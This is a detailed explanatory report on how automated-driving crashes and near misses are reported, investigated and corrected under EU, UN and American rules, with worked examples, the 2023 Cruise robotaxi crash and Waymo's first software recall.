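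Collisions belong under the critical criterion, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The annex also covers failures to meet the ADS requirements, and negotiators disagreed over whether to list a collision as an example of such a failure. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would delete the example because another driver may have caused the collision, or an obstructing road user may have appeared too suddenly for any system to react. If every collision counted as an ADS failure, authorities reading the reports would find a robotaxi hit by a drunk driver at a red light grouped with one that ran the light.

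For the van, this category matters more than the critical one because there was no collision. The company would have to ask whether detecting a visible worker only at 12 metres breaches the requirements for driving safely. If it does, the near miss is probably reportable. If the company argues that the van met the requirements because it stopped in time, the authority may never receive a separate report of the event.

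In an October 2026 list of drafting problems, the United Kingdom said that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also said that some units are undefined, that the reporting templates describe damaged areas in conflicting ways, and that it is unclear how the thresholds for single occurrences interact with the categories for systemic ones. If two companies read the definition differently, they will report different numbers of critical occurrences for the same crashes.

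At the same meeting, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class, including thresholds for the change in speed during an impact (delta-V) for every vehicle category. Measurable criteria would make reports easier to compare. However, a delta-V threshold, like the EDR trigger, could miss a collision between a heavy van and a pedestrian, so an injury criterion would still be needed to cover such cases.

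### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It legally binds only the manufacturers, suppliers and operators that NHTSA names and serves with it, which numbered 106 in March 2026 according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as ADS, whereas the EU scheme covers only fully automated vehicles.

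A crash is reportable only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was active at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The 30-second window prevents a company from omitting a crash on the grounds that its system handed control to the driver just before impact.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days | Five days |
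| Vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Other property damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month | No report |
| Other property damage of $1,000 or less, if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something | By the 15th of the following month | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, not when the crash happens. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news article counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

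The 2025 amendment narrowed the order considerably. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report every ADS crash, however minor, and tell NHTSA each month if they had nothing to report. Several companies often had to report the same crash. NHTSA says the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It now estimates the total work at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

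The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office (OMB) to collect the information. OMB last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a second notice published in May, NHTSA requests another three. It had received fourteen comments, most of which supported continuing the order, and decided to keep it unchanged. NHTSA also plans a rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation.

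In the same notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful automated interventions, because they would increase the burden on companies. The company therefore doesn't have to report the van's stop in the United States. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. If a driver behind the van had swerved and hit a lamp post, the company would have had to report it, because the order covers vehicles that contribute to someone else's crash. NHTSA could still learn of the near miss from a complaint or a news story, and it may investigate events that are not crashes.

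Small changes to the story lead to quite different reports:

| What happens | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The van stops one metre short | Yearly report; within a month if the company modifies the system to address a serious new weakness | No report |
| The van bruises the worker, who needs no treatment | No immediate notification; class unclear | Five days |
| The van hits the worker, who goes to hospital for treatment | Without delay | Five days |
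| The van misses the worker and breaks a $300 road sign | No immediate notification unless the damage exceeds the unspecified threshold | By the 15th of the following month |

The American order is therefore better at capturing minor collisions, while the EU scheme is better at capturing dangerous events that don't involve a collision. An American company must still report a safety defect once it identifies one, even if there has been no crash.

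### Missing crashes and missing kilometres

Companies can report only the crashes they learn about. This is mainly a problem for Level 2 cars, because most belong to private owners and many send little data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the reports, warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes because it learns of more. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes, but one learned of 95 and the other of 30, the first would appear about three times as dangerous. Robotaxi fleets should have fewer gaps in their reports, since operators monitor them closely.

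The order also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. If one fleet has 40 crashes in 20 million kilometres and another has 10 in 1 million, the second crashes five times as often per kilometre, but the federal data show only the crash counts. Researchers have to find the mileage elsewhere, for instance in a company's own publications. A fair comparison also has to account for where and when the vehicles drove and which crashes the company had to report. The 2025 change makes it harder to follow ADS crashes over time, because a fall in the total after June 2025 may only reflect the new damage threshold. The EU's yearly reports partly avoid the problem of missing mileage by giving rates per hour or kilometre.

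Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD (the conditions it was designed to drive in), and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees them, but outside researchers lose much of what they need to judge the cause. Without the version, for example, they can't tell whether crashes began after an update. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding technical details from competitors, and NHTSA can reject requests it finds unjustified.

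Part 5 of the EU regulation requires the granting authority to share the yearly reports with other authorities and the Commission, but does not require anyone to publish them. UN negotiators are still working on the question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom considers the confidentiality provisions too narrow, and the Commission has proposed rules for sharing the data.

All these systems also depend on companies giving a full account. After the San Francisco crash in October 2023, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian.

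### Indicators that come before a crash

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they reveal a problem only after harm has occurred. Serious crashes are also rare, so a small fleet may drive for years before its crash record reveals a problem. Leading indicators measure events that tend to precede crashes, such as near misses, late braking and driving too close. Both are types of safety performance indicator, which UL 4600 also calls for. A company that tracks late detections of pedestrians would count the incident with the kneeling worker, even though no American rule requires a report of it.

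Two common leading indicators use the gap to the vehicle or person ahead. Distance headway is the gap itself. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

When the van detected the worker, the gap was 12 metres and the closing speed 11.1 metres per second, so the time to collision was 1.1 seconds. Headway and time to collision can indicate different levels of danger. A car following 10 metres behind another at 130 km/h has a dangerously short headway, but if both drive at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. A car waiting 2 metres behind another at a red light also has a short headway but is in no danger.

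The European Commission presented a test of such indicators to the UN group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the test used SHRP2, a large American dataset from volunteers' cars fitted with cameras and sensors, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The Commission measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, headway would therefore give the crash the higher risk score about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%.

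These are good results for such simple measurements, but most warnings would still be false if crashes are rare. An AUC of about 0.88 is consistent with a threshold that catches 80% of crashes and also flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain 100 crashes. The threshold would flag 80 of them and about 200,000 harmless stretches, so about one warning in 2,500 would be correct, not 88%. An authority could use the indicator to notice that a fleet's driving has become riskier since an update, but it would be a poor basis for investigating individual events.

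The data also come from human drivers, who crash for reasons such as fatigue and distraction, whereas an ADS may keep a safe distance from every car and still fail to detect a kneeling worker. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to collect field data. It has also proposed adding leading indicators to the UN rules, which would give authorities some information about near misses without requiring a report on each one.

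An indicator that the van calculates from its own detections misses anything the van fails to detect. If the van had driven past the worker without detecting them, it would have recorded neither the gap nor the time to collision, and its statistics for the day would have looked excellent. A company can look for such cases by running a random sample of stored recordings through a slower, more accurate detection program and comparing the results with the van's original detections.

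## Who must find the cause of a failure, and how far must they go?

Crash reports and safety indicators can alert an authority to a problem but rarely explain it. The manufacturer is usually the first to look for the cause, and often the only party with the data and tools to find it. ISO 26262 (a voluntary standard), EU law and the draft UN regulation all call for manufacturers to analyse safety problems, but none specifies how deep the analysis must go. In the United States, a court can find a safety defect even if nobody has found the cause.

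### Tracing a late stop

Root cause analysis traces an event back to the causes that, if removed, would keep it from happening again. Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a stopped lorry at 40 km/h in heavy rain. It should brake at 4 m/s² and stop 4 metres short. Instead, it starts braking 0.9 seconds late, after travelling another 10 metres, and hits the lorry at about 25 km/h.

The team must first preserve the evidence. The shuttle overwrites its temporary memory within minutes, a restart can erase more, and an automatic overnight update would replace the software the team needs to examine. The team copies the logs, records the software and map versions, saves the sensor calibration and blocks updates to that vehicle. It also asks suppliers and the remote operations centre to keep their records, which they may otherwise delete on their own schedules.

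Next, the engineers reconstruct the event by aligning all the records to one clock. If two computers' clocks differ by a few tenths of a second, the team can easily blame the wrong component. In this case, the LiDAR picked up the lorry at 60 metres and the detection software recognised it, but the planner was using a list of objects that was 0.9 seconds old.

The engineers then replay the recorded sensor data through the same software on a laboratory computer, and the shuttle brakes on time. The crash may still have a repeatable cause that this replay missed, because the laboratory computer is faster than the shuttle's and runs no other programs. When they replay the data on the shuttle's own type of computer, with every program that was running that evening, the delay returns in one replay out of five.

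Two things were unusual that evening. The rain produced thousands of stray LiDAR reflections for the software to process, and the shuttle was downloading a new map. The team tests the combinations:

| | No map download | Map download |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry road** | On time | On time |
| **Heavy rain** | On time | Up to 0.9 seconds late |

Changing one factor at a time works here only if the team starts from the failing case, where removing either the rain or the download makes the delay disappear. If the team had started from a dry drive without a download and added each factor separately, it would have seen no delay and wrongly ruled out both. The team also needs to run enough replays. If the delay occurs in one run out of five, there is a 33% chance that five replays will all miss it. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 replays.

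The rain and the download triggered the failure, but the underlying cause is that the two programs share a processor and nothing guarantees the object list enough processing time. Under ISO 26262, this is a lack of freedom from interference. If the company only forbids downloads in the rain, another background task may cause the same delay at a crowded junction. The team should also ask why nobody noticed the problem earlier. Perhaps the map team began to allow downloads while the car is moving and never told the braking team. The company could then require a review of every change that affects a shared processor, which might also prevent faults unrelated to rain or maps.

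An investigator can keep asking "why?" until the answer is the company's budget or the state of the market. It is sensible to stop at the deepest cause that the evidence supports and the company can change.

Finally, the team searches the whole fleet's logs for object lists more than 0.3 seconds old. Suppose it finds 200 in a month, six of them with something in the lane ahead. The crash was then one of several dangerous events, and the others happened to end well. The search also tests the team's explanation. If many of the late lists came from drives in dry weather with no download running, the team has missed a cause.

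### What the rules ask of the manufacturer

Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, uses the term "safety anomaly" for a condition that deviates from expectations and can lead to harm. Engineers may discover one in a review, a test or a vehicle on the road. A company that follows the standard needs a process for telling the responsible people about each anomaly and for analysing, evaluating and resolving it in good time. The company can close an anomaly by putting an adequate safety measure in place, or by documenting why the anomaly poses no unreasonable risk and having that reasoning reviewed. If it can do neither, it must escalate the anomaly.

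A company could not honestly close the shuttle anomaly as "could not reproduce in the laboratory", because failing to reproduce an anomaly is no reason to think its risk is acceptable. But the standard does not specify how far the analysis must go, so the company might stop at the map download and still consider its work complete.

In the EU, the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS). This must include a documented development process that covers "failure tracking, remedy and release". After sale, the manufacturer needs processes to collect data, analyse safety-relevant incidents and accidents "caused by the engaged automated driving system", manage safety gaps that appear after registration, and update the vehicles if necessary. Periodic independent internal audits, for example every two years, check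 that the company follows these processes consistently.

The wording on incidents is circular, because a company often can't know whether its automated driving system (ADS) caused a crash until it has analysed the crash. Read literally, the wording would let a company skip the analysis by blaming another driver at the outset. An authority should expect companies to analyse every crash at least far enough to determine whether the ADS caused it.

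Suppliers are another weak point. The manufacturer must arrange for its suppliers to have safety management systems too, but those systems need not meet the provisions on analysing incidents and managing gaps after registration. If the shuttle's planner came from a supplier, the manufacturer would still have to investigate, and it would need a contract that gives it access to the supplier's logs and engineers, and perhaps its source code.

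UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, so its analysis duty does not yet bind anyone. Sidley says the same duty in the parallel global technical regulation (GTR) requires processes to monitor the ADS, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use the findings to refine the hazards the manufacturer has identified. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American car industry trade association, told NHTSA that the reporting rules call for "root cause determinations" as well as data on the fleet's performance.

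The draft UN GTR stated that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions", so a manufacturer that names its own planner as the cause of a crash may be admitting a breach. The Alliance objects that no system can meet such an absolute rule, given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physical limits on stopping. It would prefer a test based on unreasonable risk. Its criticism has some merit, because an absolute prohibition gives a company a strong reason to find that somebody else caused the crash.

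In October 2026, Japan pointed out that end-to-end models make this duty harder to fulfil. Japan has since collected views from governments and industry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agreed that No. 185 can apply to these models, that root cause analysis matters, and that the models should not become a special case. Japan now wants to explore explainability as a basis for root cause analysis and corrective action, which could lead to changes in the regulation or its guidance.

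### Two proposals for the UN guidance

In May 2026, UN negotiators received two proposals on how far an analysis should go. The first, from SAE, concerned collisions before approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if an ADS was in a collision during the manufacturer's real-world testing or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to carry out a root cause analysis and explain the result. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had addressed the causes in the final system. Collisions after deployment would fall under in-service monitoring.

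Without this proposal, a company could treat a crash in testing as part of normal development, fix what seemed to be wrong and never show the authority whether the fix dealt with the cause. But the proposal covers only collisions. If a test driver prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel half a second before impact, the company has no collision to explain, even though the software has the same weakness. By contrast, SAE's *J3018* (2020), a voluntary guide to testing prototypes on public roads, recommends reporting unexpected behaviour in general, accurately and consistently, so that its root cause can later be analysed and resolved.

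The second proposal, *Proposal to amend guidance on continuous improvement processes* (2026), came from the European Commission and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. Under this proposal, manufacturers would systematically analyse every occurrence after deployment, but an analysis would not have to lead to a corrective action. A manufacturer could close an occurrence without making every possible correction it had identified. It would decide by weighing the consequences of the problem against the impact of a change.

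There are sometimes good reasons not to correct a fault. A change that removes a rare, harmless stop may make the shuttle slower to brake for children. ISO 26262 allows a company to close an anomaly with a reasoned argument instead of a correction. But judging each occurrence separately is dangerous. Forty late stops that were each harmless may together show that the next one will hit someone, so the company also needs to analyse closed cases as a group.

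Analysing every occurrence takes a lot of work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which covers BMW's Level 3 system, gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If a fleet makes 100 such manoeuvres a day and each takes two hours to analyse, the company needs 25 engineers working eight-hour shifts every day. Most companies will probably sort occurrences automatically and study only some in depth, which makes the quality of the sorting as important as the quality of the investigations.

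GlobalAutoRegs lists no status for either proposal, and its summary of the guidance dated 13 November 2026 covers safety management and monitoring after deployment but mentions neither. The UN's vehicle-rules forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even if the final text includes both proposals, they will only be guidance.

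### A defect without an explanation

In American law, by contrast, the government can prove that a vehicle component is defective without finding out why it failed. *United States v. General Motors* (1975) concerned wheels that had broken on GM pickup trucks, which GM blamed on owners overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a component has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes foreseeable abuse by owners but not ordinary ageing and wear. The government could rely entirely on the record of failures and did not have to identify an error in engineering, metallurgy or manufacturing.

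"Significant" means more than a trivial number, and the threshold depends on factors such as the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. Under the ruling, NHTSA could argue that the shuttles' eight collisions with stationary lorries in the rain reveal a defect, without knowing anything about processors or map downloads. Being able to show a defect without identifying its cause matters even more for an end-to-end model, because its developers may never find a cause they can state precisely.

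The drawback is that failures have to accumulate first. NHTSA's *Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02* (2016) says that software can have a defect before anything has failed on the road, if the engineering cause of the hazard is known. A company that finds the processor conflict in a laboratory may therefore have a defect to report even if no shuttle has hit anything. The bulletin is guidance and does not bind the courts.

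Engineers also cannot learn what to change from a defect finding based only on a failure record. For example, the company may restrict the shuttles to dry weather and leave the processor conflict in place.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was running driverless cars in San Francisco when one of them crashed. The fullest account of the crash comes from two firms working on the company's behalf. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes Exponent's findings and draws on interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors and on more than 200,000 documents.

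At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan driven by a person hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late and had slowed only from 31 km/h to 30 when it hit her.

The car stopped after hitting the woman. Just before the impact, its sensors could detect little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. Because of conflicting measurements, the software did not track her position accurately and classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling out of traffic, so the car drove on with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching 12 km/h. A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified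 nor tracked them.

The car's diagnostics detected an abnormal difference in wheel speeds and treated it as a vehicle fault, although no equipment had broken. This caused the car to make its final stop, which ended the dragging.

The misjudged impact was only one of the technical causes. The pullover rule was also dangerous, because it allowed the car to move after hitting a person without first establishing where that person was. If the rule had required the car to stay still after any contact with a pedestrian, misjudging the impact would have done no further harm. The software also could not reliably recognise a person under the car. All three weaknesses fall mainly under SOTIF.

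Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examined events before the Cruise car hit the woman in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). One of his lessons is that a robotaxi should recognise and respond to a crash developing nearby. An investigation that started at the impact would miss this. He also notes that the commissioned reports did not set out to make safety recommendations.

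Within minutes of the impact, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that included the impact but ended before the pullover. A 45-second video of the whole event arrived shortly after midnight. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

In those meetings, Cruise planned to play the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of the written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise showed journalists footage that ended at the impact, and it kept repeating its original account after it knew about the dragging.

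| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise stops driverless service nationwide two days later |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigns |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission approves a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million |
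| November 2024 | Cruise admits that it filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits and the authorities' trust hurt the company much more.

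Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive regulators. In the first hours after the crash, Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting media reports that blamed the Cruise car instead of the Nissan. They were right about the first collision, but that did not explain why the Cruise car had moved again.

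Cruise's fleet had also driven too few miles to reveal the problem reliably. The company estimated in its recall notice that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. Engineers would have had to find the weakness through analysis, for instance by asking what the pullover would do to a person under the car.

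### The manufacturer and the outsiders

Four kinds of investigator could examine a crash like this one, although the British system applies only in Great Britain and was not yet in operation:

| Investigator | Purpose | Access to evidence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Correct the product and meet its legal duties | Its own logs, code, simulator and staff | Change the software, restrict its use or recall it |
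| NHTSA | Find safety defects and violations | Company reports, complaints, and records it demands | Order a recall and seek penalties |
| NTSB | Determine the probable cause and prevent similar accidents | Its own examination, subpoenas and help from the companies involved | Make recommendations |
| UK statutory inspectors | Identify and reduce the risks of authorised automated vehicles | Legal powers to examine vehicles and obtain information | Report findings, without assigning blame or liability |

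The manufacturer has by far the best tools for finding the cause of a failure. An outsider with the shuttle's logs may see that the object list was old, but would need the same computer, software and background programs to find out why. The Alliance argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages, and investigating a failure can require even more specialised knowledge.

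The manufacturer also has the most to lose from the answer. If the cause is in a processor that all its vehicles share, it could have to change every one, while blaming unusually heavy rain costs it almost nothing. This can distort an investigation even if nobody lies, because engineers may stop at the first plausible explanation that allows the fleet to keep running.

The Alliance wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court, because American litigants can demand a wide range of company documents. The request is reasonable up to a point, since engineers will write less frankly about a planner's weaknesses if their words may appear in a lawsuit. American law already bars litigants from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule could protect manufacturers'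 analyses, but it should not cover logs and videos, since an injured person may have no other way to prove what the vehicle did.

Investigators who do not assign blame may also get more candid answers, which is one argument for the British inspectors. Those inspectors have no record yet, but the NTSB has long experience. Its reconstruction of Uber's crash in Tempe shows how much outsiders can learn with a company's data. The NTSB lets manufacturers join investigations as formal parties, which gives it access to their specialists. This arrangement can break down, as it did in 2018, when the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation for releasing information about the crash too early. The NTSB can also investigate only a small share of crashes.

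Consumer Reports suggests the more modest improvement of having crash reports to NHTSA state whether the ADS left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system failed, whether the vehicle began a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether anyone assisted remotely. Cruise would then have had to answer a direct question about the pullover, and would have found it much harder to explain leaving it out as an oversight.

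Outsiders can also direct tests they can't run themselves. An authority could require the shuttle's manufacturer to hand over a sealed copy of the logs, replay the crash with and without the map download, and let an independent engineer watch. The company would keep its code private, and the authority would not have to rely on the company's choice of experiments. But someone at the authority would have to know enough to ask for the right test, and after the San Francisco crash some officials did not know that the car had moved a second time.

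## How must a defect be corrected, and what is a recall of software?

A company that has traced a crash to its software must still correct every vehicle that runs the same code. In the United States, a safety defect triggers a legal process called a recall, even if the manufacturer can fix every car overnight with a software update. EU law also requires manufacturers to correct dangerous vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 156 governs how manufacturers manage software updates in countries that apply it.

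### The American recall process

The U.S. Code defines a defect to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. A recall is necessary if the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In non-binding guidance, NHTSA (2016) treats software and later updates as vehicle equipment, so either can contain a safety defect. A risk is generally unreasonable if the defect is likely to cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths in future. A defect that makes a car lose control can create an unreasonable risk whatever the expected number.

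A van whose code runs as designed but fails to detect kneeling workers can therefore have a defect in performance. Engineers may argue over whether the weakness falls under ISO 26262 or SOTIF, but the answer does not affect the duty to recall.

The main duties come from the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the neighbouring sections of that law, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), usually called Part 573:

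| Duty | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Report to NHTSA | Affected vehicles, defect, risk, chronology and plan for the remedy | Within five working days of determining that the defect is safety-related; some details may follow later |
| Notice to owners | Defect, risk, how to get the free remedy and how to complain if it doesn't come | Within a reasonable time |
| Remedy | Repair, replacement, or a refund less depreciation, as the manufacturer chooses | Free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years earlier |
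| Progress reports | How the recall is going | Every quarter for two years, then yearly for three |

When the five-day deadline falls depends on when the count begins. The statute requires a manufacturer to act once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. That wording alone would let a company delay the deadline by postponing its decision. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) instead counted from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, citing a 1987 court decision. On that reading, a company that already has a convincing laboratory result can't wait a month for its safety committee to decide.

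If a manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can order a recall. It makes an initial decision, sends the manufacturer the information behind that decision and publishes a notice. The manufacturer and anyone else with an interest can then respond before the final decision. In practice, NHTSA often gets a recall by asking for one. Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, recalled three cars after NHTSA told the company it believed the software had a safety defect. Automotive Fleet quotes an NHTSA official who called this the first recall of an automated driving system (ADS).

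Parts of the statute fit software poorly. If a remedy is taking too long and people could be seriously hurt, the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to speed it up, but only if more sources of replacement parts or more repair shops would help. The delay in a software remedy is usually the time engineers need to write and test it, which extra repair shops can't shorten.

The definition of an adequate repair excludes one that substantially impairs the vehicle's operation, but the quickest way to fix software is often to disable a function. In 2022 Tesla disabled a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass stop signs without stopping, according to NHTSA (2022). No buyer could reasonably complain about losing that function. But if a carmaker sold a car on its ability to drive itself on motorways and then permanently disabled that ability, an owner could fairly argue that the car had not been repaired.

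### Why an overnight update can be a recall

A manufacturer can carry out a software recall with an over-the-air update, so owners don't have to bring their cars in. In September 2021 Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped its Autopilot assistant detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. NHTSA, which was already investigating Autopilot crashes, wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice on time. It asked what incidents had led to the update, whether the update would have changed the outcome of the crashes under investigation, and whether Tesla would file a recall.

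Without a filing, the public might never learn that the old software was dangerous. Some cars would miss the update because they were parked underground or their owners had declined it, and NHTSA would have no progress reports showing how many. An injured person might not find out that the manufacturer had corrected the relevant weakness a month after the crash.

Manufacturers have a reasonable complaint about the paperwork. Bloomberg Law notes that a company must send owners a letter by first-class mail even if the update is already complete. Tesla released its update before the letters went out in a 2026 recall for delayed rear-view camera images (NHTSA, 2026). In December 2015, Congress gave the Department of Transportation 270 days to add electronic notices to the rules, but NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) was still a proposal more than nine years later.

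Legally, a software update is a recall if the weakness it corrects posed an unreasonable risk. A smoother lane change or a fix for a harmless bug needs no filing. The boundary is harder to find with learned software, because almost every release detects some people whom the previous one missed. If each such gain proved that the old version was defective, a company would file a recall with every release, and the filings would soon stop being informative. A company therefore has to assess how much risk the old weakness posed, as well as how much better the new version performs.

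Waymo has filed reports under Part 573 even though it owns its robotaxi fleet. Part 573 applies to vehicles that have gone beyond the manufacturer's "direct control", and a company that owns and monitors every car could argue that its fleet never has. However, those cars drive among people who cannot control them.

### Waymo's first recall

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup partly in the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

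Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a defect that may have caused the software to incorrectly predict the path of a towed pickup. A towed vehicle normally follows the one in front, but this pickup's rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the truck towing it. The recall covered 444 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as one would expect when every car runs the same code.

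| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Both collisions; Waymo refers them to its field safety process |
| 15 December | Waymo discusses them with NHTSA |
| 20 December | Waymo starts to install the corrected software |
| 12 January 2024 | Every affected car has the correction |
| 7 February | After four more discussions with NHTSA, Waymo's Safety Board decides to file a recall |
| 13 February | Date of the report, according to the acknowledgement from NHTSA (2024) |
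| 16 February | Submission date printed on the published report |

The report dates the board's decision to 7 February 2023, clearly a mistake for 2024. Counting from then, 13 February was the fourth working day and 16 February the seventh. The later date may belong to a revised version. If the filing period began when Waymo "should have known", it might have begun much earlier, since the company had a correction ready seven weeks before the board decided. Waymo argued that it took longer because such a towing arrangement is exceptionally rare and the collisions were minor. Its board eventually chose to file because of the collisions' "unique characteristics".

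Waymo corrected the software quickly, first installing the correction nine days after the crash and reaching the whole fleet 23 days later. It told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that it had rigorously tested and validated the correction before installing it.

An outside engineer would learn little from the filing about the defect's cause or remedy. The cause is listed as "NR", for "not reported". The prediction software may have had a rule that towed vehicles follow the truck, or its training data may have had too few vehicles towed at an angle. Each explanation would suggest different places to look for similar mistakes. The description of the remedy is just as vague: "Software containing the remedy was deployed in a new software release." NHTSA may have learned more in its discussions with Waymo.

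By the time the public heard of the recall, there was nothing left to repair and no owner to notify. The same was probably true in May 2025, when Waymo recalled software older than a release from the previous November (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). For a company-owned fleet, a recall filing serves mainly as a public record.

### Controlling the change

Correcting a defect changes safety-related software and can introduce a new fault. The voluntary standard ISO 26262 therefore calls for change and configuration management. ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers the engineering of vehicle software updates.

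The driverless shuttle braked late because a map download and heavy rain together left its object list without enough processor time. The engineers propose to reserve 30 of every 100 milliseconds for the object list. Before anyone writes the code, an impact analysis identifies what else the change would affect. Every other program on that processor would have less time, including perhaps the monitor that checks the brakes. If the monitor used to finish in 80 milliseconds and would now need 110, it would miss its deadline, and the correction would weaken a safety mechanism that had nothing to do with the crash. The team would have to update the timing analysis and the fault trees, and rerun the tests for both the monitor and the object list.

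Configuration management records which code, network weights, map, sensor calibration and computer model each vehicle has. A fleet with two computer models and three sensor sets has six possible combinations, and a test on the faster computer provides little evidence about timing on the slower one. The company can also use the records to find every vehicle that needs the correction.

The team then repeats the verification that the impact analysis calls for. If the change is to ordinary code, the team may be able to show that most of the software is unaffected. It usually can't show this for a retrained network, because new weights can bring back errors anywhere, so it has to repeat much more of the testing.

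Many companies release an update in stages. A small first stage mostly limits the damage from a new fault, and it is a weak test for rare faults. Suppose the corrected software has a new fault that causes a dangerous event once in 2,000 hours of driving, and the fleet has 1,000 shuttles that each drive ten hours a day. If the company updates all of them at once, it should expect five dangerous events on the first day. If it updates only 20, it should expect one every ten days. But a five-day trial with those 20 shuttles gives only 1,000 hours of driving, and the chance of seeing no event is e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%, so a company that treats five days without an event as proof that the update is safe will often release the fault to the whole fleet.

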